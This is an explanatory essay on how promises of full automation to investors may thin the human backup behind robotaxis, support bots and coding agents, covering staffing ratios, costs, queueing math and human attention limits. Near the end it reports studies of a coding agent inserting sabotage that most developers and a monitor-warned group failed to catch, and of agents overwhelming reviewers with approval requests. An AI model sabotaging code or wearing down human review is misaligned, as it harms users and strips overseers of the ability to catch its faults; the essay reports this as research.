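# How investor narratives about full automation shape the human backup behind AI systems

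## What is human backup, and what makes it thin?

Companies that sell AI systems usually employ some people to support those systems. A robotaxi operator has remote staff who advise a car that has stopped at a blocked street. A company with a customer service chatbot has agents who take the cases the bot cannot settle. These people are the human backup, meaning people with the tools and authority to notice when an AI system fails and to correct it or take over. They cost money, and some companies have told investors that the need for them will end. Such a company's investor narrative, the account of future profit it gives investors, rests on full automation, in which no human takes part in the task, even on standby. Critics worry that companies making this promise will deploy systems with too few people ready to step in.

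Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the promise plainly on the company's earnings call of 28 January 2026. A shareholder had asked how robotaxis would change the number of cars sold worldwide each year. Musk replied that most trips carry one or two people, which suits the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. "There's no fallback mechanism here," he said, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). He forecast that Tesla would in time build several times more Cybercabs a year than all its other vehicles combined.

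Engineers use "fallback" more broadly. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows an ISO standard, covers both a person who takes over the driving and an automated system that brings the vehicle to a safe state. A Cybercab passenger cannot take over, but the software can still stop the car, and Tesla's staff can reach it remotely. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* directs emergency crews to request control from the company's Robotaxi Support if they need to move the vehicle briefly. Musk's remark is true of the cabin but not of the whole safety architecture, which includes the software, hardware, staff and procedures that keep a failure from causing harm.

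### Who the backup is

The most direct form of backup in a self-driving car is a safety monitor, an employee who rides along, sees the road directly, and can stop the vehicle or take over. Each car needs its own monitor, so the company pays a wage for every car, which is why removing the monitor matters so much to the business.

In remote assistance, a distant worker sends advice to an automated vehicle that still does the driving, while in remote driving the worker controls the vehicle's motion directly. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, made this distinction in a best-practice document, AVSC (2023), and most operators rely on it when they describe their staff. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, disputes it. His *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* describes a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a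 red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a mishap with crossing traffic followed. Koopman argues that, for current systems, any remote assistance that involves vehicle motion should probably count as driving. The objection is persuasive because the worker's mistake put the car in the junction, whatever the worker's job title was.

In customer service, the backup is the human agent who takes over when an AI agent cannot resolve a case. This transfer is called the handoff. Companies track the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human. A high rate can mean that the software solved customers' problems or that customers gave up trying to reach a person.

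For AI systems that write software, the backup is an engineer at an approval step, where the AI agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. Time pressure is lower than on the road, because a coding agent can usually wait an hour without harming anyone, while a driverless taxi stopped in front of a fire station for that long may cause harm.

### Five properties

Human backup is thin when it has too few people, too little time, authority or information, or no physical means to handle foreseeable failures. Information matters because a person who cannot see the problem cannot use their time, authority or physical means to fix it.

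The number of people backing up a system is easy to report but hard to interpret. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help and how long each case takes. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report on their replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's reply did say that the software resolves the vast majority of its own requests before an agent answers, which would reduce each agent's load, but the company withheld the counts needed to check this.

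Response time includes the signal delay and the time a person needs to understand the scene. Markey's office found average one-way signal delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and called the spread a serious risk. Koopman's estimates of the human delay are much longer. A driver who is mentally ready may need 10 seconds on an empty highway, but one called into a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute. A network delay of a fifth of a second is minor by comparison for a worker who only gives advice. It matters far more for someone steering by video, and the senator's report cites research in which 300 milliseconds was enough to make remote driving dangerous. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

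Companies differ in how much information they give the person. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that its remote staff see and hear what the driving system does, along with its intended actions. Motional's agents get the exterior cameras and sensors but no view or sound from the cabin. Koopman adds that a remote worker cannot feel bumps, may not be able to tell where a sound comes from, and may have poor video at night. Office workers can also lack information. A support agent who receives only a name instead of the whole chat must begin again before working on the problem, and an engineer who reads a summary of a code change knows less than one who reads the change.

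Authority is the right to make the system do something. The self-driving truck company Aurora keeps it narrow by design. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that remote specialists can only make suggestions, and that the truck follows one only if it finds a safe way to do so. Tesla allows more authority, writing in its own reply to Markey that remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Narrow authority protects against a bad instruction from a tired or misinformed worker, provided the software refuses bad instructions. Markey's office pointed to a case where it did not. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. In customer service, the equivalent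 is the power to grant a refund, and a human agent who can only repeat the policy the bot has already quoted adds very little.

The last property is the physical means to intervene, which staffing cannot replace. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* gives passengers on-screen options to pull over or to call support, but neither lets them steer. If the company's staff cannot move a stranded car, the work falls to whoever is on the scene, so firefighters have become part of the backup without having joined it. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* reports that the manual for emergency crews includes pushing the car by hand. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* that Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars.

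A shortage in one property can cancel strength in the others. For example, a hundred attentive agents can't help a car if they have no way to move it.

A smaller staff is not always a thinner backup, though, because better software needs less help. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. That is good evidence that this problem has shrunk relative to others, but it does not show how many calls remain, and the total could have risen. Whether a backup is thin depends on how it compares with the failures the operator could foresee at the time.

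### When nobody answers

Every form of human backup sometimes fails to respond, for example because all the agents are busy or the network is down. How much this matters depends on what the system does next.

Automated vehicles should reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses the industry definition from the standard SAE J3016, a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The letters to Markey describe variations on this. If an Aurora truck's request goes unanswered, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car stays where it has stopped, and the company may send field staff to it. Zoox also acts before it runs short of remote staff. It monitors how busy they are and, when the load climbs, takes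 robotaxis out of service or calls in more people.

On this account, nobody's safety depends on a quick human answer, and a shortage of staff only causes delays. Markey's office objects that the argument assumes the car can always reach a safe stop without guidance. Koopman cites a collision in San Francisco after which a car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company, made a movement intended to improve safety without waiting for remote help, and dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. Koopman also notes that dozens or hundreds of cars stopped and waiting for assistance after an earthquake or a power cut could block emergency crews.

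Customer service and coding agents have no single agreed safe state. When no human is available, a support bot can queue the customer, open a ticket or keep talking, but if it keeps talking it may go on giving wrong answers. A coding agent can wait safely at an approval step, unless someone has set it to proceed after a time limit or has switched approvals off to save time.

### What investor documents can prove

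Much of the public evidence about promises of full automation comes from four kinds of document that companies produce for investors. They differ in how carefully lawyers vet them and in how closely they relate to engineers' decisions.

US companies' annual reports, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission as Form 10-K, contain audited accounts, a description of the business and a list of risks. They can show what a company admitted on a given date, for instance that its service depends on remote staff. The risk list is weak evidence of how a system is designed, because lawyers write it broadly enough to cover almost anything. The accounts often combine the relevant costs with others. Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said on the January call that robotaxi costs were included in "services and other" and were not material, and that cost per mile was not yet meaningful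 to discuss. Investors could not have calculated from this what Tesla spent on monitors and remote staff.

A prospectus is the document a company gives to buyers when it offers new securities. US law holds companies strictly liable for false statements in it, so the wording tends to be careful. It may set out unit economics, meaning the revenue and cost per ride or per support case. A forecast that depends on support costs falling towards zero is a kind of commitment, but the engineers may or may not have built the system to meet it.

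On an earnings call, managers present quarterly results and take questions, and the talk is looser and more revealing. Calls also come with a disclaimer, so a missed date is poor evidence of a lie. Tesla's head of investor relations, for example, opened the January call by warning that actual results could differ materially from the forecasts. Calls are better evidence of motive. Musk said on the same call that the whole design of the Cybercab aimed at the lowest full cost per mile of autonomous driving, which is about as direct a statement of a design reason as an investor document is likely to contain. Omissions can be informative too. When a shareholder asked whether the shortage of people to monitor the robotaxis was holding back expansion, two executives talked about software problems, charging and service centres, but gave no staff numbers.

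A proxy statement, sent to shareholders before a vote, sets out, among other things, what executives must achieve to earn their pay. It can prove that an incentive existed, but not that the incentive changed what an engineer built. Taneja mentioned on the call that Tesla had begun to record charges for one operational milestone in Musk's 2025 pay award because the company now judged that milestone probable.

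That requires design reviews, internal messages or testimony, which mostly reach the public through regulators and courts. Dates can at least rule out some explanations. Tesla first showed the Cybercab in October 2024, already without a steering wheel or pedals, so nothing Musk told investors in January 2026 can have caused that design, though earlier promises could have.

### From promise to consequence

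The claim that investor narratives thin the backup has four steps. A company promises investors that people will leave the operation. Investors reward it for keeping that promise with a higher share price, new funding or executive pay. The company therefore removes a monitor, a steering wheel or a support team that it would otherwise have kept. Later, the system fails in a way that those people or controls could have contained.

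A company's promise of full automation is usually easy to document, but it is harder to show that investors rewarded the promise itself. Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab began carrying the public in Austin. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) attributed the rise to hopes that the taxis would catch on quickly, but investors may have been responding to a new service, whether or not its cars had steering wheels. It is even harder to tie a design choice to investors' expectations, since a company with no outside investors would also like to save on wages. The consequences can stay hidden for years, because a thin backup does no harm until the automation fails.

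Suppose a company has told investors that its cars will run without monitors by December, and in November the software still needs them. The company can thin the backup by removing the monitors on schedule and accepting the added risk. It can hide the backup, for example by moving the monitors to a remote centre and describing the service as fully autonomous. Or it can keep the backup and miss the date, in which case it loses credibility with investors and its share price may fall.

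Some companies combine these, for example by keeping a small remote team and declining to describe it. Each leaves a different kind of record. Thinning shows up in staffing figures, incident reports and product design. A missed date is public as soon as it passes. Hidden backup becomes public only when an investigator, a former employee or a journalist reveals it, so the number of known cases probably understates how common it is.

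## Why do investors pay for the removal of the last worker?

Once a robotaxi fleet runs without safety monitors, the wages of remote staff are a small part of the cost of each ride. If investors still want fewer remote workers, saving on wages is unlikely to be their main reason.

### What each step saves

The comparison is per vehicle-hour, meaning one car in service for one hour. A worker who earns *w* dollars an hour and looks after *n* vehicles costs *w*/*n* dollars in wages per vehicle-hour. The table assumes a wage of $25 and a fleet of 3,000 cars that each run 15 hours a day, or about 16.4 million vehicle-hours a year. It leaves out payroll taxes, supervisors and office space.

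| Vehicles per agent | Wage cost per vehicle-hour | Wage cost per year for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $411 million |
| 3 | $8.33 | $137 million |
| 10 | $2.50 | $41 million |
| 20 | $1.25 | $21 million |
| 43 | $0.58 | $10 million |

Going from one worker per car to one per 20 cars removes 95% of the wage cost, about $390 million a year. Going from 20 cars per worker to 43, roughly the figure Waymo reports, saves another 67 cents per vehicle-hour, or $11 million a year. Dismissing every remaining worker would then save less than $10 million more. Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in early 2026, according to The AV Market Strategist's *Deep Dive* (2026), an industry newsletter. At that volume, $11 million a year is about 42 cents a ride.

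Nearly all of the saving comes from sharing workers between cars, because moving the driver to an office saves little by itself. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that if each vehicle has its own remote operator, the only cost advantage over a driver on board is the lower wage that outsourcing allows, so developers may never staff a fleet that way.

A more detailed cost model shows the same pattern. In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) compared a robotaxi service with a traditional taxi firm, using observation of working services, company and regulatory documents, and interviews with 27 experts. They found that labour was still a significant cost for robotaxis, although their total operating cost was lower than a taxi's. Costs were highly sensitive to staffing when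 each worker covered few vehicles, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly. After that, annual mileage and the share of time each car was in use mattered most.

Some operators can still save a lot on wages by assigning more vehicles to each remote assistant. WeRide, a Chinese company, went from 10 vehicles per assistant in 2024 to 40 by early 2026. At the table's wage, that would save $1.88 per vehicle-hour. In the Middle East, where its service is newer, WeRide reported only three vehicles per assistant in late 2025 and aimed for ten, which would save $5.83 per vehicle-hour. Wages alone are a good reason to make that change. At 40 vehicles per assistant, however, The AV Market Strategist describes remote operations costs as "becoming marginal".

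The strongest cost argument for going further depends on the size of future fleets. Goldman Sachs expects about six million robotaxis worldwide in 2035, in a market worth about $415 billion, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. If all of them ran 15 hours a day, 67 cents per vehicle-hour would come to $22 billion a year, around 5% of that market. That is probably too high, since Goldman expects about half the cars to be in China, where wages are lower. Even so, an investor who values a company on its 2035 fleet has more reason to care about the last few agents than one who looks only at its current accounts.

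Cost alone therefore explains the removal of the driver far better than it explains cuts to a remote team that is already small.

### Pony.ai's break-even

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator listed in New York and Hong Kong, has published enough to test this against a real service. On 2 March 2026, it announced that its newest cars had broken even in Shenzhen. According to the company's release, *PONY AI Inc. Achieved Gen-7 Robotaxi UE Breakeven in Shenzhen* (2026), each car averaged 338 yuan a day in net revenue from 23 orders. A footnote says the costs this revenue had to cover include remote assistance and the wages of ground staff, along with depreciation, charging, maintenance, insurance, parking and network costs.

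By Pony.ai's own measure, a car can cover its costs while people still support it. Daily revenue of 338 yuan per car is about 22.5 yuan an hour over a 15-hour day. A separate worker for each car would have to cost less than that, even before the company's other expenses, so Pony.ai had to remove the driver. The last cuts to remote support would add little. Suppose, for illustration, that a remote assistant costs 40 yuan an hour. With 20 cars per assistant, the wage comes to 30 yuan per car per day, or 9% of revenue. With 40 cars, it is 15 yuan. Doubling the number of cars per assistant would gain the company about as much as one extra order per car per day.

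Pony.ai attributes its better results partly to staffing. Its blog post *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* lists a "streamlined remote-assistant-to-vehicle ratio" among the reasons. The post also reports a 70% fall in the cost of parts for the self-driving kit.

The break-even claim has limits. The Shenzhen figures cover one month, which included the Chinese New Year holiday, and Pony.ai said travel had raised demand during the holiday. In Guangzhou, the company declared break-even just two weeks after its new cars entered commercial service, according to SMM's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year*. Pony.ai warned investors not to rely unduly on the Shenzhen result.

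Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article on whether Pony.ai's growth can last, notes that the measure also leaves out much of the company's spending: research at head office, launches in new cities and overseas expansion. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai made a gross profit of $7.9 million and had operating expenses of $76.6 million. Saving 15 yuan a day on each of its 2,768 robotaxis would have improved that quarter's result by about $0.6 million. Cutting remote staff could not have made Pony.ai profitable, and an investor who wanted a profit soon would have done better to ask about research spending.

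Outsiders also cannot tell how many people the service needs. Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Lou Tiancheng, has said that 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operations. Huxiu points out that the company has not made clear whether those three include remote assistants, engineering support or head office staff. Pony.ai employed 481 people in operations at the end of 2025, when it had somewhat more than 1,000 robotaxis. Some of those employees presumably worked on its trucks, and the fleet has more than doubled since, so the headcount may be compatible with Lou's figure, but investors have no way to check that figure.

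### What the remaining workers signify

Whatever the current wage bill, investors have at least three reasons to care about small support teams. They may expect the margins of a software company, want a business that can grow without hiring, or count the wages of today's drivers as future revenue.

Investors hope for software-like margins because writing a program costs a great deal, but supplying it to one more customer costs almost nothing. Gross margins above 70% are common among software companies. A service that needs more staff whenever it gains customers cannot work this way. Pony.ai presents part of its business in software terms. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (Yang, 2026), a news item on the company's third-quarter results, reports that partners buy its robotaxis and then pay a licence fee for as long as the cars run, which the company regards as high-margin recurring revenue.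 Pony.ai's finance chief pointed out that revenue had risen by 75.2% in a year while operating expenses rose by only 3.1%.

The accounts do not yet look like a software company's. Third-quarter gross profit was about 18% of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue from products, mainly complete vehicles sold to partners, grew 124.5%, nearly twice as fast as revenue from services. Most of the software-like income is still a forecast, which investors can more easily believe if the number of support staff barely rises as the fleet grows.

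Hiring also limits how fast a company can expand. Remote assistants at Pony.ai train for about a month and then typically work for six months under one-to-one supervision, according to KrASIA. A company that adds 1,000 cars at 43 vehicles per agent needs 23 more agents on duty. Keeping one agent on duty day and night takes at least four full-time employees, so the company must find about 100 people and start training them more than half a year ahead. At 20 vehicles per agent, it needs over 200. The wages would still be modest, but because of the delay, the company could lose a city to a competitor that gets there first.

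During a recent round of earnings calls, analysts pressed Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu on the costs behind their growing fleets, Wang Xiaojuan reports in *从无人驾驶到无人运营，Robotaxi开始重算商业账* (2026), an article about the industry's move from driverless cars to running fleets with few people. Wang writes that the cost of running each car can fall only if spending on staff and depots grows more slowly than the fleet.

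Wages also matter to investors because they set the size of the market. A company that sells software to taxi firms competes for what those firms spend on software, whereas one that replaces drivers competes for what they spend on drivers, and every worker who stays makes that market smaller. The International Energy Agency puts the driver at more than half the total cost of some conventional taxis, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). *Driverless — but not humanless — vehicle systems* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston) reports that some companies and researchers regularly claim automation will "zero out" labour costs for robotaxis, which treats all of that spending as available.

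The evidence suggests that some jobs would remain after automation. In the 2024 cost model, a shift from taxis to robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. The remaining jobs tended to pay better, so the wage bill would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of jobs. These results depend on assumed staffing levels, and no city has yet made the shift.

A later study, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), explains where the remaining work comes from by examining the whole taxi service, including the parts of a driver's job other than driving. It found that automation split some tasks among several roles, merged others into new or larger jobs, and created further roles to support the automated system. Taxi drivers, for instance, also charge or refuel the car, clean it and check it for damage. At a robotaxi company, depot workers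 do these tasks, and the company has to pay for the depot.

Removing the last remote assistant would therefore leave a company with many other employees. The company would also still have to pay for its cars, a cost that ride-hailing firms largely avoid because their drivers usually supply them. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared roadways platforms and benefits integrating autonomous travel choices* argues that the high fixed cost of vehicles and digital infrastructure gives robotaxis very different economics from human-driven ride-hailing. Ride-hailing companies had invested in self-driving cars largely to escape drivers' wages, but UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* describes a model in which they might not make the profits they hoped for. Salvador reports that, as of August 2026, robotaxi rides still cost more than conventional ride-hailing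 in the United States and China, although the gap had narrowed.

Investors are also interested in the number of vehicles per agent because it seems to show how good the software is. Human Progress, a website, reprinted a passage in which the newsletter The AV Market Strategist compared Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent with the 20 that Pony.ai had reported in early 2025. The newsletter said the gap mattered for the "investment thesis" behind robotaxis. That claim is hard to reconcile with calling the cost marginal, unless the ratio matters mainly as evidence about the technology.

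The ratio of cars to remote agents is poor evidence if companies can choose it. A company can raise the ratio by improving its software, or by giving the same agents more cars and letting passengers wait longer. The published figures are also hard to compare. Waymo's figure of 43 includes parked cars, so the number of active cars per agent is lower. Goldman estimates that the industry now has only six vehicles per remote worker, rising to 26 by 2035. The difference between Goldman's current estimate and Waymo's figure suggests that analysts and companies count different groups of staff.

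### Why managers might go along with it

Managers may make a cut they know is unwise if the share price depends on it. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) shows how this could happen. Managers in the model care about both today's share price and the company's long-run value. They can raise present earnings by giving up a larger amount later. Investors cannot see them do this and use present earnings to predict future ones, so higher earnings raise the share price.

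Investors in the model know that managers inflate earnings, so they discount the reported figures. An honest manager's company then gets the same discount, even though the manager has not inflated its earnings.

Suppose cutting a remote team adds $11 million to this year's profit and $15 million to the expected cost of later accidents and stranded cars. The cut makes the company $4 million worse off. Investors cannot see how well the team copes, so they assume every operator has made the cut and subtract $11 million from each company's profit to estimate its real strength. An operator that kept its team reports $11 million less than the others, and investors still subtract another $11 million. If investors pay $10 for every dollar of profit they expect to last, keeping the team lowers the company's market value by $110 million until they learn why its profit was lower. Every manager who cares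 enough about today's share price will make the cut, and no company will look better than its rivals.

The model applies only if managers have a reason to care about the current share price, such as an executive pay award in shares or a plan to raise money soon, and if investors cannot see the damage. Robotaxi operators come close to meeting the second condition, since all seven that Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their cars need help. But the sums at Pony.ai are too small to change anyone's view of its earnings. Stein's reasoning fits better if investors look at vehicles per agent instead of profit. A company that keeps spare agents for bad days then appears to have worse software than one that does not, and it cannot easily prove otherwise. More disclosure would weaken the effect, because investors could see what the spare agents were for.

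In *A Catering Theory of Dividends* (2004), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler argued that investors sometimes pay too much for shares with a popular feature, and that managers respond by supplying that feature. They measured demand for dividends by comparing share prices, relative to the accounting value of company assets, between companies that paid dividends and companies that did not. When investors valued dividend payers more highly, more companies began to pay dividends.

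Full automation could be another feature that managers offer because investors favor it. If investors pay more for a company that seems to need no people, its managers gain by making it look that way, whatever it spends on wages. Catering would also explain why removing the very last worker matters, since "no humans" is a simpler label than "few humans". But Baker and Wurgler tested their theory on dividends, which anyone can observe. Staffing is much easier to disguise, so a manager who wants the label may keep the human backup and hide it.

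*Behind the Startup* (2024) draws on the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky's fieldwork at AllDone, his pseudonym for a San Francisco company that ran an online marketplace for local services. Its venture capital investors wanted rapid growth and a higher valuation. The engineers could not automate everything fast enough to meet those demands, so contractors in the Philippines did routine work by hand that customers might have thought software did. Another team, in Las Vegas, dealt with customers by phone.

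Pressure from investors made AllDone depend on people, because hiring low-paid contractors was quicker than writing finished software. This counts against the claim that a story about automation always leads to fewer backup workers. A young company that needs its product to work before the next funding round may add staff and say little about them. AllDone was a single start-up and its product posed no risk to road users, but the pressure that Shestakofsky describes is common among companies that rely on venture capital.

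### Whether share prices reward job cuts

All three accounts assume that investors reward certain choices. A rise in a company's share price after a job cut doesn't prove this, because the wider market may have risen too. Economists therefore use event studies, which estimate how the shares would have moved with the market over a few days and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news.

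The method works badly when several pieces of news arrive together. Suppose a company publishes strong quarterly results, raises its profit forecast and announces that AI will let it cut a third of its staff, all on the same afternoon. If its shares rise by 10%, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the job cuts. Even if all of it did, investors might be reacting to the end of ordinary overstaffing, and AI might just be the explanation the company preferred to give.

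Older research gives little reason to assume that job cuts please the market. In *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (2009), Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock found that the share prices of large American companies tended to fall after they announced job cuts in the 1970s, and that the reaction became less negative over the following decades. One explanation they examined was that companies had once cut jobs mostly because demand was weak, and later did so more often to become efficient. Investors have to guess which reason applies. A manager who attributes job cuts to AI encourages them to assume the reason is efficiency, and so has an incentive to mention AI even when weak sales are the real problem.

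Event studies of job cuts also provide little evidence about human backup, because most of the people who leave in a large round of cuts never had the job of correcting an AI system. The data would include a company that dismissed thousands of staff but kept all its remote agents, and would omit one that dismissed 20 remote agents without announcing it.

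## How much human backup does a system need?

A company that runs 3,000 robotaxis has to decide how many remote agents to keep on duty. Telephone companies once faced the same problem with calls and operators, and in 1917 the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula for it that call centres still use. The formula gives the number of people needed to answer requests promptly, but not the chance that they will notice a fault or make the right decision.

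### Staffing as a queue

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that reach the agents per hour. The handling time, τ, is the average time an agent spends on one request. Multiplying them gives the offered load, *a* = λτ, the average number of agents the work would occupy if nobody had to wait. For example, 120 requests an hour at half a minute each give a load of 1, enough to keep one agent busy all the time.

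A company with *c* agents on duty needs *c* to be greater than *a*, or the queue will keep growing. Some requests wait even then, because they come at irregular moments and sometimes find every agent busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability, *C*, that a new request has to wait:

*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

*X* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

*S* adds up the relative likelihoods of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *c* − 1 agents busy, so it covers every case in which an agent is free. *X* covers every case in which all *c* agents are busy. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Requests that have to wait spend an average of τ/(*c* − *a*) in the queue. The formula holds if requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, handling times follow an exponential distribution, and nobody in the queue gives up.

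Operators do not publish their request rates, so the following example is hypothetical. In it, 70 agents support 3,000 vehicles, about the numbers Waymo has reported, and each request takes 30 seconds.

| Requests per vehicle-hour | Offered load (agents' work) | Chance of waiting | Average wait for those who wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Almost zero | Under 1 second |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 seconds |
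| 2.5 | 62.5 | 26% | 4 seconds |
| 2.75 | 68.75 | 83% | 24 seconds |
| 3 | 75 | Nearly everyone, once a queue forms | Over 4 minutes after one hour, and rising |

At one request per vehicle-hour, the agents are idle almost two-thirds of the time. At three, 9,000 requests arrive each hour and the agents can finish only 8,400, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour. They clear 140 requests a minute, so after one hour a new request waits more than four minutes, and after two hours more than eight.

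Most of the deterioration comes at the higher request rates. Going from 2 requests per vehicle-hour to 2.5 raises the chance of waiting from one in 200 to one in four. Longer requests have the same effect as more frequent ones. If each car made only one request an hour but each request took 90 seconds, the load would also be 75.

Large fleets need proportionally fewer spare agents. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) describes the usual rule, which is to add a margin proportional to the square root of the load. With a margin of twice the square root, a load of 25 requires 35 agents, and a load of 2,500 requires 2,600. The spare capacity falls from 40% of the load to 4%, with about the same quality of service. An operator that grows a hundredfold could go from 86 to 115 vehicles per agent without improving its software or neglecting its cars.

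### When many systems ask at once

The square-root rule works because independent requests tend to even out, but a single event can make many cars request help at the same time. Suppose a power cut leads 1,000 of the 3,000 cars to request help in the same minute, and each case takes two minutes because the traffic lights are dark. Seventy agents would need about 28 minutes to reach the last car, even if they ignored every other request. Waymo's cars had this kind of trouble when much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025.

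Smaller bursts also raise the number of agents needed. If the average load stays at 25 but requests arrive in groups of 20, perhaps because a closed road has blocked 20 cars at once, the standard deviation of the number of agents needed rises from 5 to about 16. Staffing two standard deviations above the average then takes about 57 agents instead of 35, although the total number of requests has not changed.

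In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) worked out a general rule for staffing a remote support centre. In the design they studied, a car in difficulty sends many people simulations of what might happen next, so one request creates a batch of tasks. They found that staff numbers must grow in direct proportion to batch size, but more slowly than the rate of requests. A manager who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

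The same study supports moving staff out of the cars. For urban taxi fleets of 1,000 vehicles, Daw and colleagues found that remote support needed no more people than a safety monitor in every car, even with batches of 500 tasks. But they took their request rate from test reports for 2018, in which Cruise's cars drove about 5,200 miles between disengagements, when automated driving stops and a human has to take over. At that rate, a taxi that drives 70,000 miles a year would request help about 13 times, so the finding may not hold for a fleet whose cars request it every hour.

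Demand from the public also comes in bursts. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* found that calls to New York City's 311 line varied more than independent calls would, so much that the square-root rule would leave the centre short of staff. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017), a tutorial on such rules, suggests setting spare capacity according to how much arrivals actually vary. That helps with ordinary fluctuations, but a company has little data for estimating demand after a rare event such as an earthquake.

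In an extreme emergency, no affordable margin of backup staff is large enough. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* considers a future in which all driving in the United States is automated and the authorities restrict movement in an emergency. In this scenario, 19,072 remote drivers would face 147,000 simultaneous requests, or nearly eight each. An operator has to plan for such a day by making the wait harmless or by having people it can call in quickly.

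In customer service, the AI bot itself can cause the surge. Suppose 10,000 customers an hour contact a company, its bot settles 90% of the cases, and each of the other 1,000 takes a human agent six minutes. That is enough work for 100 agents, and the company has 120. If a faulty update cuts the share of cases the bot settles to 80%, the company needs 200 agents. After an hour, 800 customers are in the queue and a new one faces a 40-minute wait. Some will hang up, which shortens the queue without solving their problem.

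The same arithmetic applies to code review, but the shortage of reviewers is harder to see. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute and that focused human readers get through 20 to 40, so one agent writing without pause could occupy three to ten reviewers. Unread code can wait safely, but a reviewer under pressure can cut the handling time by skimming, which clears the queue without a proper check of the code.

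### What a person can notice and understand

Erlang's formula counts an agent as useful from the moment they are free. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied control rooms in industrial plants, gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which may include the hardest tasks. Operators then lose skill through lack of practice. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than normal operation did.

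Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training. Investor narratives tend to include the opposite claim, that spending on people can fall as interventions become rare. Both can be partly right, because fewer requests reduce the number of agents a company needs, but the remaining agents may each cost more to keep competent.

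People are also poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited laboratory research which found that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can alert them instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

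The vigilance problem affects a safety monitor more than a remote assistant. The monitor has to spot danger unprompted, perhaps after weeks of uneventful driving. The assistant usually steps in only when the car requests help, which avoids the vigilance problem but relies on the car to detect that it is in trouble.

Even an attentive person may accept a system's suggestion when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents encourage this bias by producing more material than a person can review and by asking for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Their article is a position paper, but some experiments are consistent with its argument. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor displayed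 explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

Understanding a situation also takes time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on drivers who take over from automation, reports an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Those drivers were already in the car, and a person can grip a steering wheel long before understanding the scene. According to Bainbridge, plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing.

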